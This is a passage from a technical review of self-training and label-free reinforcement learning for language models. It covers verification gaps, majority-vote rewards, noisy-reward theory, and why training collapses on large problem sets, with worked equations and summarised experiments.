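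Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to ten epochs of self-training. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the curves accounted for over 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Its accuracy on the MATH training questions rose from 30% to 45%. But many processes that level off look exponential, and Sun and colleagues call their mathematical model phenomenological, meaning that it describes the pattern but is not derived from how networks learn.

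Measuring capability by log-probability is a more serious weakness, because a model that becomes more confident in a wrong answer counts as more capable. The selection also favors likely responses, so it tends to produce a positive gap even if the model cannot recognize correct reasoning.

Oddly, the formula for the limit also implies that a solver that starts out worse can end up better. Let $\alpha=3$, $\beta=1$, $G_\infty=0$ and $U_v(0)=20$. A solver that starts at 30 ends at 15, but a worse one that starts at 40 ends at 10. With the coefficients fixed, this happens because the worse solver's larger gap also improves the verifier more.

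The equations also leave open why the gap closes. In the earlier example, the model is right 60% of the time on a question, and the judge accepts 90% of right responses and 40% of wrong ones. If the judge's errors are independent from round to round, each round of filtering and exact retraining multiplies the odds of a right response by $0.9/0.4=2.25$. Accuracy then rises from 60% to 77%, 88% and 94%, and continues towards 100%. If the judge instead always accepts the same 40% of wrong responses because they contain an error it never detects, accuracy again rises to 77% in the first round, but the judge accepts every wrong response that remains, so the gap is zero. How far training can raise accuracy therefore depends on whether the judge's mistakes repeat, which can't be determined from a single measurement of the gap because the initial gap is 17 points in both cases.

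### Learning to judge without learning to solve

It might seem that a model must be able to produce correct answers before it can recognize them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove otherwise, even when the same probabilities serve both purposes. They score a response by how much its probability has risen since a reference model:

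$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a scale factor. By the theorem, $r$ can rank every correct response above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$, while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. The proof multiplies the probability of each correct response by this factor, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. If correct responses start with a total probability of $10^{-12}$ and the factor is 100, the model judges responses perfectly but still needs about ten billion attempts to produce a correct one.

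To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the model ranked a valid route above an invalid one 99.3% of the time, but it never produced a valid route. Because the training used labelled pairs, the experiment doesn't show that a model learns to recognize correct answers on its own. It does show that recognizing them isn't enough for self-improvement if none of the model's samples are correct.

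Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it better at judging solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to generate solutions became little better at checking them, and sometimes worse, while training on verification greatly improved checking.

The gap between a model's ability to verify a fact and its ability to state it depends on how often the model has seen that fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they became unable to state the original facts sooner than they became unable to verify them. After an update replaced an answer, the models stated the new one but often accepted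 both as correct.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models could often neither state nor verify facts with very little coverage in public sources, such as winning lottery numbers. They could verify facts with more coverage, and could both state and verify those with the most. This qualifies Song and colleagues' finding of almost no gap for facts, although the two measures differ. Suppose a model states the right fact 1% of the time and judges both right and wrong candidates correctly 75% of the time. Filtering its own answers raises accuracy only to about 3%, because nearly all the answers it starts with are wrong.

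### The capability threshold

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested how much self-judgment helps models of different sizes solve Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Google's Gemma 3 models wrote solutions, judged each one several times, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. In a second version, the model revised a rejected solution after feedback from its own judge. Training puzzles had two or three people, and test puzzles had two to eight.

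| | Before training | Own judgments | Own judgments and revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The column for own judgments shows the result from the best of four acceptance thresholds. The other three thresholds reduced the smallest model's accuracy. That model improved with true labels, so the quality of its own judgments limited its improvement. Small models also often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when revising them.

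Qi and colleagues suggest that self-training on these puzzles requires a starting accuracy of about 30%. They tested only three model sizes, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 7.8% and 31%, and it may not apply to other tasks and methods. Intuitor, for instance, improved a 3-billion-parameter model by using the model's certainty instead of its verdicts.

A model that passes the threshold is still limited by its own judgments. Three self-judged rounds brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 44.1%, while one self-judged round followed by one round with true labels brought it to 53.2%, so the model could still learn from better judgments. On ordinary mathematics, where Qi and colleagues trained on more open-ended problems, the gains were much smaller. For example, the MATH500 score rose from 75.8% to 77.4%.

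### Errors that solver and judge share

Larger models do not always gain more from judging themselves. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most when a model from a different family checked them. Among the instruction-tuned and reasoning models, better solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. In the Qwen families, post-training that included GRPO improved problem solving but reduced the gain from self-judgment.

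This seems to conflict with the growth of the relative gap that Song and colleagues found, but they studied older base models. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models, while solving a problem, already use much of their ability to judge. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's responses and 73% of the DeepSeek models' responses, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate check then has fewer errors left to detect.

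*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports results for two models that differ widely in how often they reject their own wrong solutions. On MATH500, a model built on Llama 3.1 70B accepted all 385 of its correct solutions, but also 100 of its 115 wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted solutions would raise accuracy from 77% to 79%. The 8-billion-parameter version accepted 266 of its 295 correct solutions and 70 of its 205 wrong ones, so the same filter would raise accuracy from 59% to 79%. Because these figures pool different questions, part of the apparent gain may come from rejecting solutions to hard questions more often.

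A judge may accept a wrong answer because it is lenient or because it makes the same error itself. To separate these causes, *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each one. Judges were more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes, even after the paper adjusted for each judge's leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were.

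A model can make the same error when it solves a problem and when it checks the answer. For example, a model that adds fractions by adding their tops and bottoms gets $1/2+1/3=2/5$, and if it checks the sum by the same rule, it accepts the result. Sampling more responses or repeating the check doesn't help. Neither calibration nor the generation-verification gap explains which errors solving and checking share. If a model is calibrated, 30% of the answers it holds with confidence 0.7 are wrong, but calibration doesn't identify which ones. The gap measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, but doesn't explain why the judge misses particular errors.

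Changing how the model judges its responses can catch some of the errors it misses. Song and colleagues found that a single model's judgments often differed depending on the method used. For Qwen2-1.5B, filtering by the probability of the word "Correct" gave a gap of 5.3 points, and filtering by a reasoned score gave 2.8. Requiring a response to pass both filters gave 7.7.

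## Majority vote as a reward on a single problem

A majority vote rewards a wrong answer if the model gives that answer often enough. We can calculate the effect of this reward exactly for one problem with two possible answers.

### The average update

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and one particular wrong answer otherwise. A single logit $z$ sets the probability, $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. In each round the model answers three times, and every response that agrees with the majority gets a reward of 1. Under plain REINFORCE, a rewarded right answer pushes the logit up by $1-p$, a rewarded wrong answer pushes it down by $p$, and the update is the average over the three responses. At $p=0.6$, apart from the step size, this gives:

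| Right answers out of three | Probability | Change in the logit | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | +0.400 | +0.086 |
| 2 | 0.432 | +0.267 | +0.115 |
| 1 | 0.288 | −0.400 | −0.115 |
| 0 | 0.064 | −0.600 | −0.038 |

The contributions add up to 0.048. For any $p$, as Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives, the average update is

$$F=p^3(1-p)-(1-p)^3p=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

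The two-to-one votes cancel, so the average update comes entirely from the unanimous votes. Under GRPO, unanimous votes have no effect, and every two-to-one vote moves the logit by the same amount towards the majority. But the average update is $\sqrt2\,F$, so the choice of algorithm changes only the speed.

At $p=0.4$ the average update is −0.048, so the model moves away from the right answer as fast as it moved towards it at $p=0.6$. With an answer key, the average update would be $p(1-p)=0.24$ in both cases. The vote multiplies this by $2p-1$, which shrinks it to a fifth of its size in both cases and reverses its sign at $p=0.4$. Larger groups make the update larger but don't change its direction. With nine responses, the factor at $p=0.6$ rises from 0.2 to 0.42. On average, the answer that is more likely at the start becomes more likely until the model always gives it.

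### How fast the leading answer takes over

He and colleagues state a convergence theorem for this process with any number of possible answers. Let $q_k$ be the total probability of responses with the majority answer after $k$ updates. According to the theorem, if the same answer wins every vote and $q_k$ rises at every update, then $q_k$ converges to 1 geometrically with rate $e^{-1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta=1$, each update would shrink the gap between $q_k$ and 1 to about 37% of its previous size.

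These two assumptions do not guarantee geometric convergence to 1. The sequence 0.6, 0.75, 0.825, 0.8625, ... keeps rising but never reaches 0.9. The sequence $1-0.4/k$ approaches 1, but each halving of the gap takes twice as many updates as the one before, so the convergence isn't geometric.

The proof in the paper's appendix relies on a stronger assumption. The exact optimum of the penalized objective multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, and the proof requires every update to cover at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to that optimum. The gap then eventually shrinks at each update by a factor of at most

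$$1-\eta_{\min}\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})$$

This equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only if every update reaches the optimum. If each update covers 1% of the distance and $\beta=1$, halving the gap takes about 110 updates instead of less than one.

The two-answer model does not meet even the stronger assumption under a plain policy gradient. When $p$ is close to 1, the logit moves by about $1-p$ per step, and a given change in the logit changes $p$ less as $p$ approaches 1. Each step therefore shrinks the gap $1-p$ by an amount proportional to $(1-p)^2$, so the gap falls only as $1/t$. For GRPO with an error-free reward, *Rate or Fate?* derives a gap that falls as $1/t^2$, which is faster but still not geometric.

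The theorem uses a penalty measured from the current model, which changes during training. If the penalty were measured from a fixed base model instead, the process would stop early. With $\beta=1$ and a starting probability of 0.6, the majority answer's probability would level off at about 80%.

He and colleagues checked their assumptions by training on four MATH500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per vote. The winning answer never changed. Its probability started between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and reached at least 98.5% by step 50. Between steps 20 and 50, the remaining gap to 100% shrank by factors of 11 to 44, but four runs of this length aren't enough to distinguish a geometric decline from a steep polynomial one. They do support the weaker conclusion that training concentrates probability on the answer that leads at the start, even if it starts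 with far less than half the votes.

### Twenty-five problems trained separately

In a larger experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH500 problems, again one at a time, for 100 epochs each. The reward was the average log-probability of the response's tokens rather than a majority vote, so the experiment tests label-free sharpening in general. They tracked whether the model's greedy answer was correct.

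Training changed the correctness of the greedy answer on only 3 of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it had started with, whether or not it was correct.

The theory can explain the exceptions. On the two problems that improved, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the response with the highest reward in each group was usually right, and training moved the model toward the rewarded answer. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward response kept alternating between right and wrong.

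### Errors that more samples can and cannot cure

A vote can be wrong because the model prefers the wrong answer, or because an unlucky sample hides the fact that it prefers the right one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates the two exactly for questions with two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the chance that a vote among $m$ responses picks the less probable answer. The chance that the vote is wrong is then

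$$U=B+(1-2B)\,V,\qquad V\le e^{-2m\,(p-1/2)^2}$$

The bias $B$ does not depend on $m$, while the variation $V$ falls exponentially as $m$ grows. The bound is loose for small groups:

| Responses per vote | Bound on $V$ at $p=0.6$ or $0.4$ | Actual $V$ | Vote wrong at $p=0.6$ | Vote wrong at $p=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| 33 | 52% | 12% | 12% | 88% |
| 101 | 13% | 2% | 2% | 98% |

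More samples make the vote more accurate on the first problem and less accurate on the second. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than the most popular wrong answer.

The model's own outputs cannot reveal the bias, because a 90% majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong. The variation is easier to address, because close votes are visible. The same paper proposes a training method that makes smaller updates after close votes. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adding this adjustment raised the method's accuracy from 42.0% to 45.8% on 83 AMC competition problems and from 72.3% to 73.3% on MATH500.

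Rewarding the majority answer could not help where the majority was wrong. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 2025 AIME problems, almost none of the majority answers were correct. Agreement among the responses still rose towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

### A race decided early

Under the average update, the leading answer wins, but actual training uses a few random samples at a time. If two answers start with similar probabilities, chance in the sampling can put the runner-up ahead, and the average update then favors it. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens.

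Let $\zeta_0$ be the initial gap between the two leading answers, measured as the logarithm of their probability ratio, and let $\eta$ be the step size. If every answer has its own logit, then for small steps

$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx P\big(\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}\;Y>\zeta_0\big)$$

where $Y$ is a standard normal variable and $\bar\sigma$ depends on the group size and on the other answers. The square root comes from two effects. Each vote adds noise with a variance proportional to $\eta^2$, and it takes a number of votes proportional to $1/\eta$ before the lead is too large for noise to reverse. The total variance is therefore proportional to $\eta$.

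For two answers, three responses and rewards measured from the group average, the constant is easy to work out. Near a tie, each vote adds a variance of $\frac{4}{27}\eta^2$ to the gap, and the average update widens the gap by a fraction $\frac16\eta$. This gives $\bar\sigma^2=\frac{4}{27}\big/\frac{2}{6}=\frac49$, and the runner-up's chances are:

| Starting probabilities | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.01 |
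|---|---|---|
| 52% and 48% | 35% | 11% |
| 55% and 45% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 60% and 40% | 3% | under 0.001% |

Noise can make a right answer win when it starts slightly behind, but it is equally likely to make one lose when it starts slightly ahead. Smaller steps make the outcome more predictable but no more likely to be correct.

In a neural network, answers share parameters instead of having separate logits, so an update that makes one answer less likely also affects the others. Suppose a question has ten options, with A in the lead and B second, and the other eight steadily lose votes. If A shares more with those eight than B does, the updates that lower them also push A down, and B can overtake it even without lucky sampling. The assumption in He et al. that the majority is stable can therefore fail even with unlimited samples. This can happen even while the majority answer's probability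 is rising, because a rival can rise faster at the expense of a third answer.

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject multiple-choice test. For each of three models, they chose 500 questions with ten options and trained on each question separately until one option reached 95%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 113 of the questions had a wrong answer in first place and the right one in second, so whether the model ended up correct often depended on which answer won.

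Before any training, they measured how strongly the parameters linked the options' logits, then simulated the race with these links held fixed. The simulations predicted whether the leader would win more accurately than a logistic regression fitted to the actual outcomes. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, the mean squared error of the forecast probabilities was 0.117, compared with 0.183 for the regression. The simple law that ignores the links did badly, and matched the outcomes only if the step size was inflated by a factor of 12 to 40.

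In the runs that continued for 300 steps, the answer also never changed on any of the 1,792 questions where it had settled.

The forecasts ranked questions well, but their probabilities were too extreme for the two smaller models and not extreme enough for the largest. The two-leader formula also fails when a third option is close behind. A check before training flagged some runs for this reason, and among those with at least three close options, a third option won 31% to 61% of the time. The main limitation is that the models answered with a single letter and no chain of thought. When a model reasons at length before giving a free-form answer, the set of competing answers isn't known in advance, and nobody has shown that the same calculation works.

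### Youden's index

Voting is one of many unreliable ways to grade answers. *Rate or Fate?* offers a general theory of noisy rewards, in which a single number determines the direction of training. Let the true-positive rate be the chance that a right response earns a reward, and the false-positive rate the chance that a wrong one does. Youden's index is the difference:

$$J=\text{true-positive rate}-\text{false-positive rate}$$

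Under GRPO, the advantage of a right response is on average $J/\sigma$ higher than that of a wrong one, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J>0$, right answers gain probability and the model learns. If $J=0$, training favors neither right nor wrong answers on average, and the model drifts. If $J<0$, training favors wrong answers, which the paper calls anti-learning. With a fixed positive $J$, noise slows training, but the probability of a right answer still approaches 1.

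To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests. The model started at about 12.8% on separate problems, and after two epochs it reached:

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
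| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction changed where the theory predicts. Two epochs are too few to show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one. The formula $J/\sigma$ suggests why the two runs with $J=0.3$ also differ. At the starting accuracy, rewards vary much less if the only errors are false negatives, so dividing by $\sigma$ makes the push about 2.3 times as strong.

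When $J=0$, the reward carries no information about correctness, so any improvement must come from something else. This theory does not explain why some models still gain a lot from random rewards.

### Why a model's own errors differ from random noise

The vote has a Youden's index too. With three responses, a right response earns a reward if at least one of the other two is right, and a wrong response earns one if at least one of the others is wrong. Therefore

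$$J=\big[1-(1-p)^2\big]-\big[1-p^2\big]=2p-1$$

This is the last factor in $F$. At $p=0.6$ the rates are 84% and 64%, and $J$ is 0.2. At $p=0.4$ the rates are 64% and 84%, and $J$ is −0.2.

The vote's errors depend on the model being trained, unlike the coin flips in the programming experiment. A random checker with $J=0.2$ keeps that value throughout training, but the vote's $J$ changes with $p$. On a problem where $p$ starts at 0.6, $J rises towards 1 during training, so the labels get better. On a problem where $p$ starts at 0.4, $J$ falls towards −1, and the labels get worse because the model has learned from them. *Rate or Fate?* allows $J$ to change over time but leaves the case in which the model and reward change together to future work.

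The outcome depends on whether the errors repeat, as it does when a model judges its own solutions. Random errors by a checker average out over many rounds, but a majority vote tends to repeat the same error on the same problem.

Du, Huang and Li (2026) prove in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the expected vote reward differs from the expected true reward if a hidden common influence makes the sampled responses resemble one another. They also object that a vote discards information. If a wrong answer gets seven votes and the right one gets four, the four correct responses earn nothing.

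Their remedy starts by rewarding each answer in proportion to its share of the responses, weighted by the model's certainty. Proportional rewards alone would not change which answer wins. With two answers and three responses, the average update under REINFORCE is $\frac23F$, so the leading answer still wins, only more slowly. Only the parts of the method that use certainty can reverse the outcome, such as a bonus for rare answers that the model writes with confidence. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 19.8% with the full method, compared with 15.8% with TTRL. That gain depends on certainty being a better guide to correctness than the number of votes.

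### A test set of independent problems

If problems did not influence one another, the theory would predict that each problem in a test set ends at 0% or 100% accuracy, depending on which answer was most common at the start. Final accuracy on the set would equal the share of problems that the untrained model gets right by majority vote, apart from a few where the top answers were nearly tied. For a calibrated model, this share is at least as high as the accuracy of a single response.

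Accuracy could still rise and then fall. Suppose each problem has one possible wrong answer, and the model starts with an 80% chance of answering correctly on 60% of the problems and a 45% chance on the rest, for an average accuracy of 66%. Under the average update for three responses, the first group improves quickly while the second, which starts close to a tie, declines slowly. Accuracy climbs to about 68% before falling to 60%, while agreement among the responses keeps increasing. A random checker with a $J$ of 0.32 on every problem, equal to the average $J$ here, would instead eventually raise accuracy to 100% on all of them.

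*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* compared the problems models solved during training with those the initial majority vote had answered correctly. On MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of those problems and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved nearly all of them, which is close to the prediction. But both models also solved some problems on which the initial majority had been wrong. Close initial votes could explain a few of these, and what the models learned from other problems could explain the rest.

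The theory that treats each problem independently also predicts that the number of training problems does not affect the result on any one of them, and that final accuracy can fall below the initial majority-vote accuracy only through problems whose top answers were nearly tied at the start. Both predictions fail when one network is trained on many problems.

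## What happens when many problems are trained together

A network uses the same parameters for every problem it trains on, so an update for one problem also changes its answers to others. This can improve its answers to problems outside the training set, but it can also lead the network to the same wrong behavior on many problems.

### Transfer from problems with wrong answers

He and colleagues tested whether training on one problem improves answers to others, in a setting where this seemed least likely. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six MATH500 problems, one at a time, with the average log-probability of the tokens as the reward. On each problem the highest-reward response was usually wrong, so training reinforced a mistake. Yet on two problems the model had not trained on, the greedy answer changed from wrong to right.

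The model's answers to those two test problems were unusually easy to change from wrong to right. They are the same two problems that the model had learned to answer correctly when trained on them directly, because their highest-reward responses were usually correct. Training that made the model more decisive in general could therefore produce the right answers, even if the model learned no correct mathematics from its mistakes.

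In a larger test, He and colleagues used 32 problems from DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They chose problems on which a wrong answer had won more than 40% of 64 votes. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was correct, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen.

How much training improves performance on other problems depends on the base model, even when the training answers are correct. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on eight mathematics problems with known answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's reward kept rising for 302 steps, by which point the model had gained 29.7 points on MATH500 and 10.5 on a set of hard science questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's reward peaked after 55 steps, and the model gained only 10.8 and 3.9 points. According to a language model used as a judge,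 the reasoning in Llama's correct responses supported the answer much less often than Qwen's did, which suggests that Llama had partly memorized the eight answers.

### The rise and fall of label-free training

He et al. compared training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on all of DAPO-17k using majority-vote rewards with training it using the true answers. At first, the majority-vote model scored as high or higher on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later, its majority-vote reward kept rising while its benchmark accuracy fell, and the rewards agreed less and less with the answer key.

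For five label-free rewards, they then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size per update, the KL penalty and the number of responses. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways:

- With majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly.
- When the reward was the probability of the whole response, responses became too short.
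- When the reward was low average entropy or high average log-probability, the model repeated itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so adding more of it improves the average.

Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, also found that every label-free reward they tried eventually failed on validation problems, so they stopped each run at its best validation score. Their most successful reward, which only penalized length, raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 41.0% to 63.1%, compared with 62.6% for training with true answers.

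A length penalty uses neither votes nor confidence, so the match between confidence and correctness cannot explain this gain. The gain may come from shorter responses finishing within the length limit more often. Qwen3-8B started slightly below the 42.7% scored by the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which weakly supports this explanation.

### Small and large training sets

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on random subsets of DAPO-17k. Every run had 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model returned to each problem more often when the subset was small:

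| Problems in the training set | Visits to each problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

Across three random seeds, every run on 512 problems collapsed and no run on 32 problems did. Too much practice on individual problems can't be the cause, because the model saw most problems in the largest set only once. A theory that treats problems independently can't explain the pattern either.

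He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model locally, while training on a large set changes its overall behavior. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice as large. This supports their description but does not explain why more problems move the model further.

The result helps explain why test-time training often works. Training the same model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, without their answers, raised accuracy on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, and accuracy stayed up.

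### The part played by wrong labels

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong majority answers cause the collapse. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for two passes through DAPO-17k. One run used true answers, another used majority votes, and a third used majority votes but gave zero weight to every problem where the vote was wrong. The second run improved and then deteriorated rapidly, while the third stayed stable. The results were similar with Phi-4-mini and with a set of Knights and Knaves puzzles.

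Masking wrong votes requires an answer key, so this is a diagnostic test, not a label-free method. It also removes both the votes that were wrong from the start and those that became wrong during training. The latter matter because the votes became less accurate before the model's performance dropped.

Wang and colleagues then corrected only some of the wrong votes. They ranked the wrong votes by the distance between the GRPO advantages under the vote and under the true answer. Suppose a wrong answer wins four of eight votes. The distance is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7, if three of the other four responses are right, and 2.8 if none is. Correcting the votes with the largest distances greatly reduced the collapse. Runs that corrected other wrong votes, chosen at random or by the model's uncertainty, still collapsed.

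Wrong labels can be much less harmful if they stay fixed during training. Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answers before training. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept improving with up to 70% wrong labels, although Llama models got worse at 50%. Majority voting instead produces labels that change with the model. With this method, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the number of problems, but the contrast suggests that collapse requires labels that change with the model's errors.

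### The Model Collapse Step

Base models differ greatly in how long they can train without labels before collapsing. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with those from an answer key. Under majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. For a version of the Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, agreement stayed above 80% throughout training.

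The paper proposes using the training step at which a model collapses as a quick way to choose a base model for training with true answers. Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more from such training. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. With settings that sped up collapse, the seven short runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training.

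The evidence is limited. Of the seven models in the fast runs, three collapsed within 22 steps and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two groups. Identifying when a model collapses, as He et al. define it, also requires comparing the rewards with an answer key, although they say the measure needs no true answers.

Training before reinforcement learning can affect whether majority voting improves a model. After Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning traces for 43,500 mathematics problems, majority voting improved the model. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. The benefit was largest when the model had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

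### A race between separate and shared changes

Ding offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. Take $N$ yes-or-no questions, with a logit $z_i$ that is positive if the model leans toward yes on question $i$. Part of each logit belongs to the question alone and part is shared:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

Here $v$ is a general preference for yes, and the coupling $\lambda$ determines how strongly it affects each question. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for a certain number or answer format.

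Under majority voting with three responses, a question on its own follows the average update $F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is now the probability of yes. When the questions train together, each logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average over all questions. The first term has a factor $1/N$ because training visits each question less often as the set grows. The second term does not, because every question updates the shared preference.

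If half the questions lean toward yes and half toward no by the same amount $a$, their effects on $v$ cancel. But this balance can be unstable. For example, when $a=0.5$, the model gives its favored answer 62% of the time. If random sampling then raises every logit by 0.1, the yes-leaning questions, now at 0.6, push the shared preference up with a strength of 0.067, while the no-leaning ones, now at −0.4, push it down with a strength of only 0.047. The shift toward yes therefore grows.

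The effect reverses for questions on which the model is confident. At $a=2$, the same shift gives an upward push of 0.076 and a downward push of 0.084, so the shift shrinks. The reversal happens at $a=\ln(2+\sqrt3)\approx1.32$, where the favored answer has a probability of 79%.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the questions become confident before the shared shift takes over. A small shift $w$ grows at the rate $\eta\lambda^2F'(a)\,w$, while the questions' own leanings grow at the rate $\eta F(a)/N$. Dividing one by the other eliminates time:

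$$\frac{d\ln w}{da}=\lambda^2N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}$$

Adding this up from the starting value $a$ to the boundary gives the total growth. The shift is multiplied by $e^\Lambda$, where

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\,\ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}$$

and $F^*\approx0.0962$ is the value of $F$ at the boundary. If the shift begins at a small value $\delta$, called the seed, it can overturn the minority when $\delta e^\Lambda$ is about 1. The critical number of questions is therefore

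$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

For $a=0.5$, $F(a)$ is 0.0576 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.514. With a seed of 0.01, the numerator is 4.61, so the critical number is about 896 questions at $\lambda=0.1$ and 224 at $\lambda=0.2$. At $\lambda=0.1$, the shift grows by a factor of 1.7 with 100 questions, 10 with 448 and 100 with 896. Well above the critical number, the model ends up giving the same answer to every question. The majority-vote reward is then perfect, but accuracy is only the share of questions for which that answer is right.

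The theory also fits runs with a fixed number of steps, like those of He and colleagues. The shared push per step does not depend on the set size $N$. But in a small set, training repeats each question so often that the model becomes confident before the shift has grown.

### Simulations

Ding simulated the model with random sampling, starting from majority answers that were right on 80% of the questions. In runs that collapsed, accuracy fell to 50% while the reward rose to 99.9%. At $a=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the transition came at about 536 questions instead of 896. Sampling noise produced an effective seed of about 0.02, and the shift only had to outgrow the questions' own leanings. Collapse therefore began at $\Lambda\approx2.6$, and it began at roughly the same value for other couplings and starting confidences.

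The critical number rose with starting confidence, from 189 when the favored answer began at 54% to 8,740 when it began at 75%. When it began at 80% or more, the favored answer did not change on any question in any run. Batch size had little effect, but the critical number was about nine times as high with Adam, a standard optimizer for language models.

The threshold reported by He and colleagues lies between 128 and 512 problems. With $a=0.5$ and Ding's value of 2.6, this range corresponds to a coupling between 0.1 and 0.2. But Ding did not measure the coupling in a pretrained language model, and the formula can match any threshold if $\lambda$ can be chosen freely.

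### Tests on a small transformer

Ding also trained small transformers to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Each network learned from correct answers until it was 82% to 92% accurate, then continued training with majority voting alone. In the plain network, a parameter change could easily favor one answer on all inputs. A second version canceled any general preference for one answer by processing each input twice, the second time with the halves swapped, and subtracting one result from the other.

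The second version never collapsed in 168 runs, even with 2,048 training problems. When Ding added back a strong shared preference, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the collapse, because the experiment directly removed and restored that direction. One plain network never collapsed with 16 problems and always did with 512 or more.

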